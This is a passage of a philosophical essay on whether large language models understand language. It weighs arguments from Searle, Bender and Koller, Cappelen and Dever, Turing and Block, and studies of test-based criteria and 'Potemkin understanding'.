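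We also have reasons to distrust our reaction to the story. Searle would need roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to work out a single token by hand for an LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers. At one a second, that would take him more than 6,000 years. A reader who pictures a man shuffling cards isn't picturing a calculation that long, and has little idea what it could amount to. The reaction may also be about consciousness rather than understanding. Searle ties the two closely together, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject the tie might hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. The man in the room doesn't experience the symbols as meaningful, but that rules out understanding only if understanding requires such an experience.

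Other critics agree that the man and his rulebook don't understand, but say the missing condition is contact with the things the symbols stand for. In the robot reply, engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is causally connected to hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera only sends the man more symbols, and that the man still understands nothing because he doesn't know that some symbols come from a camera or that others move an arm. Searle adds, correctly, that critics who make this reply concede his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. But he again makes the doubtful inference that because the man doesn't understand, the robot he is part of doesn't either.

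### Learning meaning from text

Searle's argument covers every computer program, while Bender and Koller's argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) covers only models that learn from text alone. They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page and bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent behind it. Intents are about something outside language, such as a bear or a broken window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Training text contains only the *e* of each pair, so they argue that a model trained on text alone cannot learn the relation, however much text it is given.

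They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult she has designed for throwing coconuts, it can get by with vague praise. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. O can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and couldn't pick either out if it saw one.

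Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that a person who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because the dictionary defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Language researchers disagree about whether text-only models are in the same position. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey that asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

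Part of the octopus story is out of date. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a plea like A's, and its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas O had only two people's chat to learn from, and their argument doesn't depend on any particular failure. But O's failure makes the story persuasive. If O sends A good instructions and she survives, the reader has to rely on the definition of meaning to see why O still didn't understand her.

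Several philosophers deny that speakers need direct contact with a thing to refer to it. According to the externalist theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to a person because a causal chain links today's use of the name to the occasion when he was first given it. A speaker can therefore be wrong about nearly everything Kurt Gödel did and still refer to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to LLMs, which are trained on text by people whose words are linked to things by such chains. Cappelen and Dever make the same point against the octopus argument. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China but can talk about them, and they think it absurd to require that speakers be able to pick out whatever their words refer to.

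One difficulty for this reply is that Kripke thought a speaker must intend to use a name as the person she got it from did, and it isn't clear that LLMs intend anything. As Millière and Buckner report, Steffen Koch suggests that an LLM's design can take the place of this intention, because engineers build it to carry on past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement because people sometimes pass names on involuntarily. Neither proposal easily explains how LLMs can introduce new names, such as names for the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters.

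A bigger difficulty is that reference isn't enough for understanding. "Paris" in a railway timetable refers to Paris, but the timetable understands nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald start from a similar comparison, in which LLMs are a cultural technology whose words inherit their meaning from human authors. So externalism gives a good answer to the charge that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, but someone who accepts that answer can still deny that the chatbot understands them.

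In a more ambitious reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine. Text contains a lot of information about such networks, so a model could learn meanings from it. If they are right, the many sentences in the training data that connect ice, water and density carry much of the intent behind "ice floats". But Millière and Buckner note that Ned Block, who developed the theory, required the network to link sensory inputs with behaviour, and LLMs have neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical connections between words amount to the inferential connections the theory requires.

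### The demand for a body or senses

Block's requirement is similar to the popular idea that understanding needs a body. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words. The lack argument here is that understanding "tickle" requires having had the sensation, an LLM has never had it, and so the LLM doesn't understand the word.

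The argument is plausible for tickles but doesn't generalise well. People understand inflation and the number seven without having a sensation of either, and a person who has never felt a tickle could still know that tickling makes people laugh, that it is hard to do to oneself and that people shouldn't do it to strangers. To deny that LLMs understand anything, a sceptic needs a broader condition, and several have been proposed. Yann LeCun says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, since most of our knowledge comes from interaction with the physical world, but he allows that the reality could be simulated. Other writers require a living body, with nerves, hormones and a digestive system. In a 2022 opinion piece, LeCun and Jacob Browning described systems trained on language alone as "doomed to a shallow understanding". That is a weaker verdict than Searle's, because it grants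 these systems some understanding.

Murray Shanahan states the demand more exactly. He says that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can update it appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply that many people are too dogmatic to do this but still have beliefs. This reply is weak, because even dogmatic people constantly update their beliefs about things they don't care about, such as where they left a cup.

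Cappelen and Dever's better reply is that LLMs do update on new information. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence dropped to 0%. A sceptic will object that ChatGPT received only more text and never encountered a marble. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told things is a way of encountering facts, and that our own contact with marbles is mediated too, by our eyes and hands.

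A person can check what she hears against what she sees, but a text-only model can check testimony only against more testimony. Cappelen and Dever think more testimony is enough, since someone who doubts all testimony can equally doubt all her senses. They are right that a second kind of source doesn't refute someone who doubts everything, but it does help catch ordinary mistakes. Writers copy one another's errors, whereas a false rumour that a bridge is closed doesn't change what a person sees when she gets there.

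### What cameras and tools change

When Bender and Koller wrote, language models were typically trained on text alone. By 2026 many leading systems also take in images and sound, search the web, run programs and operate other software, and some control robots. These changes matter a great deal to some arguments that models lack a condition for understanding, and not at all to others.

The octopus argument changes most, because a model that learns from captioned photographs hasn't learned from form alone. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with something else. They also argue that a model that had read a great many computer programs, but never seen what the programs do, couldn't learn to carry one out. A system that runs its own code and reads the results gets the kind of information that their imagined model lacked. They could still object that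 a photograph of a pond isn't a communicative intent, but the dispute would then be about how much a picture contributes to meaning.

Tools also make Shanahan's condition easier to meet. If a chatbot runs a program it believed would work, gets an error message and revises that belief, it has updated on evidence that nobody wrote down for it. Similarly, it can check a report that a pond has frozen against a webcam photograph. The verdict may then apply only to the model together with its tools.

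Adding cameras to a model doesn't affect Searle's argument. He answered the robot reply in 1980 by treating the camera's output as more symbols, and modern models do convert images into lists of numbers before processing them further. Engineers have now built the robot, but that gives anyone who found his answer convincing no reason to change her mind. Cameras also don't give a system hormones or the ability to feel a tickle.

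Some recent sceptics choose a condition that no improvement in the machine could meet. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that taking part fully in language means holding a position in a practice where people make commitments, ask one another for reasons and bear the consequences when they are wrong. He says that only the human does any of this in an exchange with an LLM. He treats whether LLMs understand as a secondary question, but a sceptic can easily use his condition to argue that they do not. The condition concerns a system's standing among people, so no behavioural evidence from a new product can show that the system meets it, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that standing. This makes it harder to refute the claim that LLMs lack the condition, but also harder to believe that understanding requires it, since someone alone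 on an island, with nobody to answer to, presumably still understands why ice floats.

### The Game of Lacks

Cappelen and Dever call this kind of exchange the Game of Lacks. The sceptic first claims that LLMs lack something needed for understanding. The defender can then reply that it isn't needed, or that it is needed but LLMs have it.

The defender can show that a condition isn't necessary by finding someone who understands without it. Humans are the best source of examples because they vary so much. Cappelen and Dever suggest that before we hold a condition against LLMs, we should check that it doesn't also exclude some people. Shanahan has written that LLMs don't share the "form of life" that underlies trust and mutual understanding among humans. Hermits and people from very distant cultures don't fully share our form of life either, but they can think and speak. Animals can serve as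 examples too. Bender and Koller say that people acquire language through joint attention, being aware of what another person is attending to and guessing what she wants to communicate. If some animals use a language without being capable of joint attention, then it isn't necessary for language, though it may be how human children learn.

Some proposed conditions can be refuted by pointing to people who understand without meeting them. People born blind understand a great deal, including much about colour, so sight isn't necessary for understanding. Each sense is missing in somebody, but that doesn't show that anyone has managed without all of them. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but she still had touch, and she learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand. No one has learned a language without any sensory contact, so human cases can't show that such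 contact is unnecessary. Cappelen and Dever mention that most people believe in gods who think without bodies. That shows that many people find bodiless thought conceivable, which is some evidence against defining thought as requiring a body, but not much evidence about how minds work.

A defender can try to show that a condition is present by looking for it in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever tentatively suggest that LLMs may perceive the world through text. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of Mongolia, it is disposed to continue with "Ulaanbaatar", and this disposition may give it evidence that the answer is correct, much as a sentence's sounding wrong gives us evidence that it is ungrammatical. We can't always say why a sentence sounds wrong, but exposure to the language has trained us well enough that we can rely on our reaction. Their suggestion risks making the condition too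 easy to meet. If any causal route from the world to a system's output counts as perception, a thermostat perceives the temperature, and a sceptic who asked for perception meant more than that.

The defender can also start from the understanding and infer that the condition is met. Suppose detectives have evidence that Smith murdered Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and Smith doesn't own one. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to doubt that he has a gun is that fewer than half the people in the area own one, the detectives should conclude that he has a gun. If the only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and of the local gun shops' records has turned up nothing, they should start to think that he is innocent. The claim that Smith owns a gun if he is the murderer can support either conclusion,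 depending on whether the evidence is stronger that he is the murderer or that he has no gun.

Some critics say that ChatGPT has no concept of truth and therefore no competence with language. Cappelen and Dever agree that competence requires a concept of truth, but they are confident from observing ChatGPT in conversation that it is competent, so they conclude that it has one. Whenever the sceptic persuades them that understanding requires something further, they conclude that ChatGPT has that too.

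### How anyone could know that a condition is necessary

The sceptic's claim that understanding requires condition L also needs evidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) doubt that we have much. They examine arguments that an LLM's training or mechanism rules out a mental capacity. One is that LLMs can't understand text because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions anyway, especially when developers train it on human preferences, and that it is very hard to prove that it hasn't.

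Their more general objection is that cognitive science is too young for us to say with much confidence what a given capacity requires. Their example is the argument that LLMs can't be conscious because they have no bodies. They grant that LLMs have no bodies, but scientists still dispute whether consciousness requires one, so someone who thinks an LLM might be conscious need not accept that requirement. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims that lacking something rules out a capacity.

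Their example concerns consciousness, but the point also applies to understanding, where philosophers disagree even about whether truth is necessary. If we aren't sure of the requirement, we shouldn't be sure of the sceptic's conclusion, though this doesn't prove that LLMs understand or that a body is unnecessary. A few necessary conditions seem secure. For example, something that understands questions must not react to all of them in the same way. LLMs meet that condition, and the conditions they fail, or may fail, are mostly disputed.

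### When a missing condition should change one's mind

Sceptics will naturally object that Cappelen and Dever's argument from understanding to the condition begs the question, because it assumes that the chatbot understands, which is what the two sides disagree about. A confession is evidence against Smith whether or not he owns a gun, but a chatbot's good answers are different, because sceptics often argue that a system without L could give the same answers. Searle designed his room to show this. Cappelen and Dever admit that many readers will feel shortchanged if they hear their argument repeatedly, so they also offer other replies.

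Some arithmetic shows how far each side is right. Suppose a teacher has questioned a chatbot at length about ice, and her credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that it understands why ice floats is 0.8. Her credence that it lacks L is 0.6. She has never thought that the two matters were connected, so she treats them as independent and multiplies:

| | Has L | Lacks L |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | 0.32 | 0.48 |
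| Doesn't understand | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Now a sceptic convinces her that understanding requires L. She has to rule out the possibility that the chatbot understands but lacks L, to which she gave a credence of 0.48. Her credences in the other three possibilities add up to 0.52, so she divides each by 0.52 to make them add up to 1. Her credence that the chatbot understands becomes 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62, down from 0.8. Her credence that it has L becomes 0.40/0.52, or about 0.77, up from 0.4. So the sceptic has made her less confident that the chatbot understands, but he has also made her think that it probably has L, which he said was missing.

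If she had been 95% sure from the start that the chatbot lacked L, her initial probability that it both understands and has L would have been 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The possibilities not ruled out, including this one, would add up to 0.24. Her credence that the chatbot understands would then fall from 0.8 to 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17.

When she accepts that understanding requires L, she multiplies her odds on understanding by her credence that L is present. Her odds began at 4 to 1. If her credence that L is present is 0.4, her odds fall to 1.6 to 1, which is a credence in understanding of about 0.62. If it is 0.05, they fall to 1 to 5, or about 0.17. Her credence in understanding falls below one half only if she was more than 75% sure that L was missing.

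The teacher can therefore reasonably argue from understanding to the condition when it is unclear whether L is missing, as with a concept of truth. That argument is hopeless when L is almost certainly missing, as with the experience of a tickle, so the defender has to argue instead that understanding doesn't require L.

The sceptic's complaint is also partly right. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 that the chatbot understands and 0.4 that L is present ends with a credence of about 0.43 that L is present. The argument raises people's credence in L only to the extent that they already thought the chatbot understood. The teacher commits no fallacy if she has good evidence, but her argument gives the sceptic no reason to agree with her. And if she comes to think that a system without L would have answered her questions about ice just as well, she can no longer treat understanding and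 the presence of L as independent, and has to reconsider whether her 0.8 was justified.

She may also doubt the requirement itself, as Grzankowski and colleagues recommend. Suppose she started out 95% sure that the chatbot lacks L and, after thinking it over, is 80% confident that understanding requires L. Her credence that the chatbot understands is about 0.17 if the requirement holds and 0.8 if it doesn't, so her overall credence is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.29. That is more than two thirds higher than it would be if she were certain of the requirement.

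The more conditions a definition of understanding has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is unnecessary. If a definition lists five conditions, and each is 80% likely to be necessary, independently of the others, then the probability that all five are necessary is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The definition probably includes at least one condition that understanding doesn't require, and a system that fails the definition may have failed only that one.

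This doesn't weaken every lack argument that mentions five conditions. If a chatbot lacks just one of them, the sceptic needs only that one to be necessary, which is 80% likely. If it lacks all five, the sceptic needs at least one of the five to be necessary, which is more than 99.9% likely (1 − 0.2⁵). An argument like Butlin and Viebahn's is less secure because it moves from interests to sanctions to assertion, and fails if any step fails. If three independent steps are each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is about 51%.

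The figure of 0.999 overstates the sceptic's case, however, because real conditions aren't independent. The demands for a body, for senses and for grounding all draw on much the same view of how words get their meaning. If that view is wrong, probably none of the three is necessary.

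## Attributing understanding because a test is passed

To show that a chatbot understands, we need a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one, and the usual candidate is passing a test. If passing some test guaranteed understanding, any system that passed would have whatever understanding requires, so we wouldn't have to settle whether that includes a body, senses or a concept of truth.

### Turing's imitation game

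Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked how well a machine would do in the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must identify the person.

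The game is about thinking, but Turing also connected it with understanding. He pointed out that examiners already use a one-player version, the oral exam, to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a student has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks if "a spring day" would do as well, and the student says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the student objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that even a sceptic would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this well.

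Philosophers disagree about whether Turing meant the imitation game as a definition of intelligence. Ned Block, in an essay included in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), reads him as defining intelligence by behaviour. Judging by Turing's own remarks, he probably meant something weaker, that a pass was evidence good enough to act on. He allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it lost the game, so he didn't regard winning as necessary. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes", which people don't usually say about a definition.

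### Recent Turing tests

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two preregistered, randomised experiments on separate groups of participants. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and one of four systems at the same time, then said which was the person. If a system were indistinguishable from a person, participants would pick it as the person about half the time.

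Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the people it competed with. They picked the two baseline systems much less often, choosing ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

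These results are weak evidence about whether a system understands. Participants took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o can explain why ice floats and ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Participants also judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real people, so they must have relied on cues, perhaps a casual tone, that real people often didn't give. Five minutes of small talk is also much easier than the oral exam on a sonnet that Turing described.

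Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dispute that LLMs have passed the Turing test. They say that no study claiming a pass followed Turing's instructions precisely. When they ran his three-player game by those instructions, only one participant misidentified the LLM. The time limit may explain part of the difference, since Turing mentions five minutes in his prediction but not in the rules of the game.

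Rapaport (2026) thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent, and that passing a test for seeming human is irrelevant to the social and moral issues about taking its output at face value. That seems right about how people will treat chatbots. But a student who relies on a chatbot for chemistry still wants to know whether it understands chemistry, and she can't learn that from its score for seeming human.

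### Block's machine

A better-run test would still face an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched in 1956 and Block developed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). An interrogator can type only so much in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose programmers write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. They then write a reply to everything the interrogator could type next, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply.

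If the interrogator asks whether an ice cube would float in ethanol, the machine gives a sensible answer. But it has worked out nothing about ice or ethanol, and the programmers did all the thinking. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in lecture slides by Grant, 2022).

A monkey at a typewriter could also produce an hour of sensible conversation by accident. Requiring a reliable capacity to pass, rather than a single success, would exclude the monkey but not Block's machine, which would answer sensibly whatever the interrogator typed. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

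Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but says that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The man says the right things, but he isn't really answering her. The comparison describes well what is wrong with the machine, but the woman can't detect the whispering from the words alone, and an interrogator who sees only typed replies is in the same position.

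The objection applies to any performance-based definition of a mental capacity. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) raises it against the proposal that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. In principle, a large enough lookup table could do them too.

### Why passing can still be evidence

Nobody could build Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a machine with one response for every possible 100-word conversation, in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those conversations would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations.

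Block's machine is a problem for the definition whether or not anyone could build it, because if "understands" just meant "would pass the test", the machine would understand by definition. We could add a size limit, so that a system understands if it passes without an astronomically large store. Scott Aaronson considers this kind of reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and notes that the machine's lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A size limit is much easier to check than whether a system "grasps" anything, but the size of the store is internal to the system, so the definition would no longer refer only to behaviour.

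Evidence doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. Police can treat a man's fingerprints on a safe as evidence without ruling out that atoms fell into that pattern by chance. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the standard view that passing the test is not a sufficient condition with the strong feeling that we would still learn something from a pass. In his short post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), about a later paper, he says that no memorising machine can pass a Turing test. Łupkowski (2024), in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, goes further and holds that arguments from stored conversations are straw man arguments, and he counts Searle's Chinese Room among them.

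An LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers can't contain a table of 10¹⁰⁰ replies. If it converses sensibly on whatever subject the interrogator picks, it must be working out many of its replies in a way that needs less storage. That rules out Block's machine, but not every crude method. ELIZA has no large table either, and a program could combine memorised answers to common questions with vague replies to the rest. So a pass is better evidence when the questions are unusual and the examiner follows up vague answers, as Turing's examiner does.

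### Pelczar's defence of inputs and outputs

Not everyone agrees that Block's machine has no mind. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* defends a version of input–output functionalism, the view that two systems with the same inputs and outputs have the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. Most functionalists reject this view because they think the brain's internal organisation matters too.

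Pelczar describes a more demanding version of Block's machine. Surgeons remove your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer that runs an enormous Excel workbook. Each row of a sheet contains a code for a possible state of your senses, a code for what your muscles should do, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer finds the row that matches your senses, sends the instructions to your muscles, and opens the next sheet. Your body goes on behaving exactly as it would have with your brain. Pelczar's view is that the workbook believes that voles are mammals if you do.

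Pelczar has a causal and an evolutionary argument for identifying cognitive properties, such as beliefs, with input–output properties. He claims only that the laws of nature connect consciousness with inputs and outputs, not that consciousness consists in them. Many readers will think the workbook refutes his view, just as Block thought his own machine refuted behavioural definitions. Pelczar can reply that this reaction is only the intuition he is arguing against. The example alone can't settle the dispute, since both sides agree about how the workbook works.

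Even if Pelczar is right, passing an ordinary test isn't sufficient for understanding. His condition applies to everything that passes in and out of a brain, including vision, touch and movement, in every situation the brain could be in. A typed conversation covers only a tiny part of that range. Pelczar allows that systems with similar input–output properties have correspondingly similar minds, which gives a chatbot some chance of having beliefs. But he doesn't think we can yet judge whether existing LLMs are cognitive agents, and is more cautious on this than Cappelen and Dever.

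### A pass mark for understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, replace the conversation with an exam, and say exactly how good the answers have to be. They start by specifying the subject, which they call the scope. It is a set of questions *Q*, together with a probability distribution that determines how often each question comes up. Arithmetic for a ten-year-old and arithmetic for a professor are different scopes. A scoring function gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer that gets 0 is "ridiculous". The system understands the subject if and only if

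1. its average score is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7, and
2. the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is below some tiny limit, for example 0.001.

The second requirement distinguishes this from a normal exam. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about ice perfectly but says in the other 5% that ice is a metal. Its average is excellent, but we would hesitate to say that it understands ice. The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question, since it is an excellent answer to an open research question but a terrible answer to 1 + 1.

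Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer this as a definition, not just a test. They appeal to the pragmatist C. S. Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists of our idea of its practical effects, and they reject the 2021 Stanford report's preference for looking inside the system. Block's machine would understand under this definition if its stored answers were good enough. They could accept that conclusion, as Pelczar does. Readers who reject it can still use the criteria as a strict standard of evidence.

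### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so an examiner has to draw a random sample. Suppose a system gives a ridiculous answer to a fraction *r* of all questions. The probability that it answers *n* random questions without a ridiculous answer is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *r* is below 0.001, we need enough questions that a system with *r* = 0.001 would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

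0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the examiner needs 2,995 questions with no ridiculous answers. If the system gives exactly one ridiculous answer, the examiner needs about 4,740 questions in all. A clean run of 1,000 questions isn't enough, because a system with *r* = 0.001 has about a 37% chance of achieving one.

Testing the average score takes far fewer questions than testing for ridiculous answers. If the passing grade is 0.7, a system that averages 0.9 on 100 questions passes comfortably, because the lower bound on its true average is 0.81. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers, partly because they consider limits stricter than 0.001. They estimate that a test of this size costs six figures if a person is paid $10 to mark each answer, and the developer has to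 repeat it whenever the model changes.

The result also holds only for questions drawn from the chosen distribution. If the examiner doesn't include "Is ice colder than steam?", even 10,000 acceptable answers to other questions are not direct evidence of how the system would answer it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention this risk but suspect it is small, since a system without common sense should eventually fail the harder questions too. That is a reasonable guess about people, but the examiner would have to check whether it holds for LLMs.

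### What an explanation adds

Teachers ask students to explain their answers because an explanation covers many questions at once. A student who shows how she multiplied 347 by 286 has also shown how she would multiply other numbers. Similarly, in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, if a system reveals the procedure it used and the procedure works, the examiner can give credit for every question the procedure covers and sample only from the rest.

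Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system supplies a correct procedure for multiplication. The overall rate of ridiculous answers is then below 0.001 as long as the rate on literature is below 0.002. The examiner therefore needs only about 1,500 literature answers with no ridiculous ones among them, instead of 2,995 answers.

This saving assumes that the system really used the procedure it described and would use it reliably on similar questions. Both assumptions are doubtful when a chatbot explains itself in prose. In November 2023, Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first. ChatGPT argued for B, although the information doesn't settle the question. After they reminded it that events have duration, it explained just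 as smoothly why C came before B. They therefore require an explanation to be an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code. A chatbot that writes a program and runs it to get its answer meets that requirement much better than one that only describes its reasoning.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that LLMs can't be said to understand any nontrivial subject, though they do well on narrow ones such as the capitals of countries. Their evidence is mostly the kind of mistake ChatGPT made in 2023, so the conclusion doesn't automatically extend to later models, which would need to be tested separately. We also don't know how many people would pass, because no school could set an exam of 2,995 questions, and we normally credit a student with understanding after ten or twenty.

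### Why short exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why ten questions can be enough to test a student's understanding of a concept but not an LLM's. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher who knows the common mistakes can choose questions that expose them.

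In their framework, *X* is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. There is one correct interpretation, *f*\*, and a set *F*ₕ of interpretations that humans might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that, for any *f* in *F*ₕ,

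if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Any human who gets the keystone questions right understands the concept. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem will do. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, so a person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation, and that one question is a keystone set. But an LLM might reject the 5-8-5 poem and also, because of some quirk in its training, reject any haiku printed in capital letters. It would pass the test while misunderstanding haiku in a way that no human does.

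Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They show that keystones are a valid test for LLMs if LLMs and humans can interpret the concept in the same ways. Strictly, it is enough that LLMs can misunderstand the concept only in ways humans can.

### The Potemkin experiments

To look for such cases, they chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing examples that met certain constraints (such as a slant rhyme about friendship), and editing texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

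| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

A model that guessed would get 50% of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rates. A value of 1 then means no better than chance, and they report 0.55 where the table has 28%. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, writes lines that don't follow it, and then seems to recognise that they don't rhyme.

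They also checked whether models are consistent. A model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In another experiment, models answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, made up related questions, answered those, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also judge its own mistakes to be correct.

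### Criticism and later studies

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that a definition is a keystone for humans, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This objection is clearly right, as Wilkenfeld's fellow student memorised an entire proof without understanding it well. The post also objects that doubling the figures makes the failure rates look worse. That is fair for classification, but the post halves the figures for generation and editing too. According to the caption in the original paper, only the classification figures are scaled, so the 40% for generation and editing stands.

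Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They simulated longer keystone sets, which combined the definition with several correct classifications, and found that passing them made models only modestly better at further questions. Their measure was strict, though, since it required ten more correct answers. Someone who is right 95% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

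The larger gap is that they didn't give people a comparable test. They offer examples of mistakes they think someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but we don't know how often a person who can define an anapest would fail to write one about gratitude that starts with the letter M. The post's writer guesses that people would do better than the models, and I expect most readers would guess the same, but this hasn't been tested. Such omissions are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, counts 146 that include a human baseline and 305 that don't. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the 445 benchmarks in a recent review used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition.

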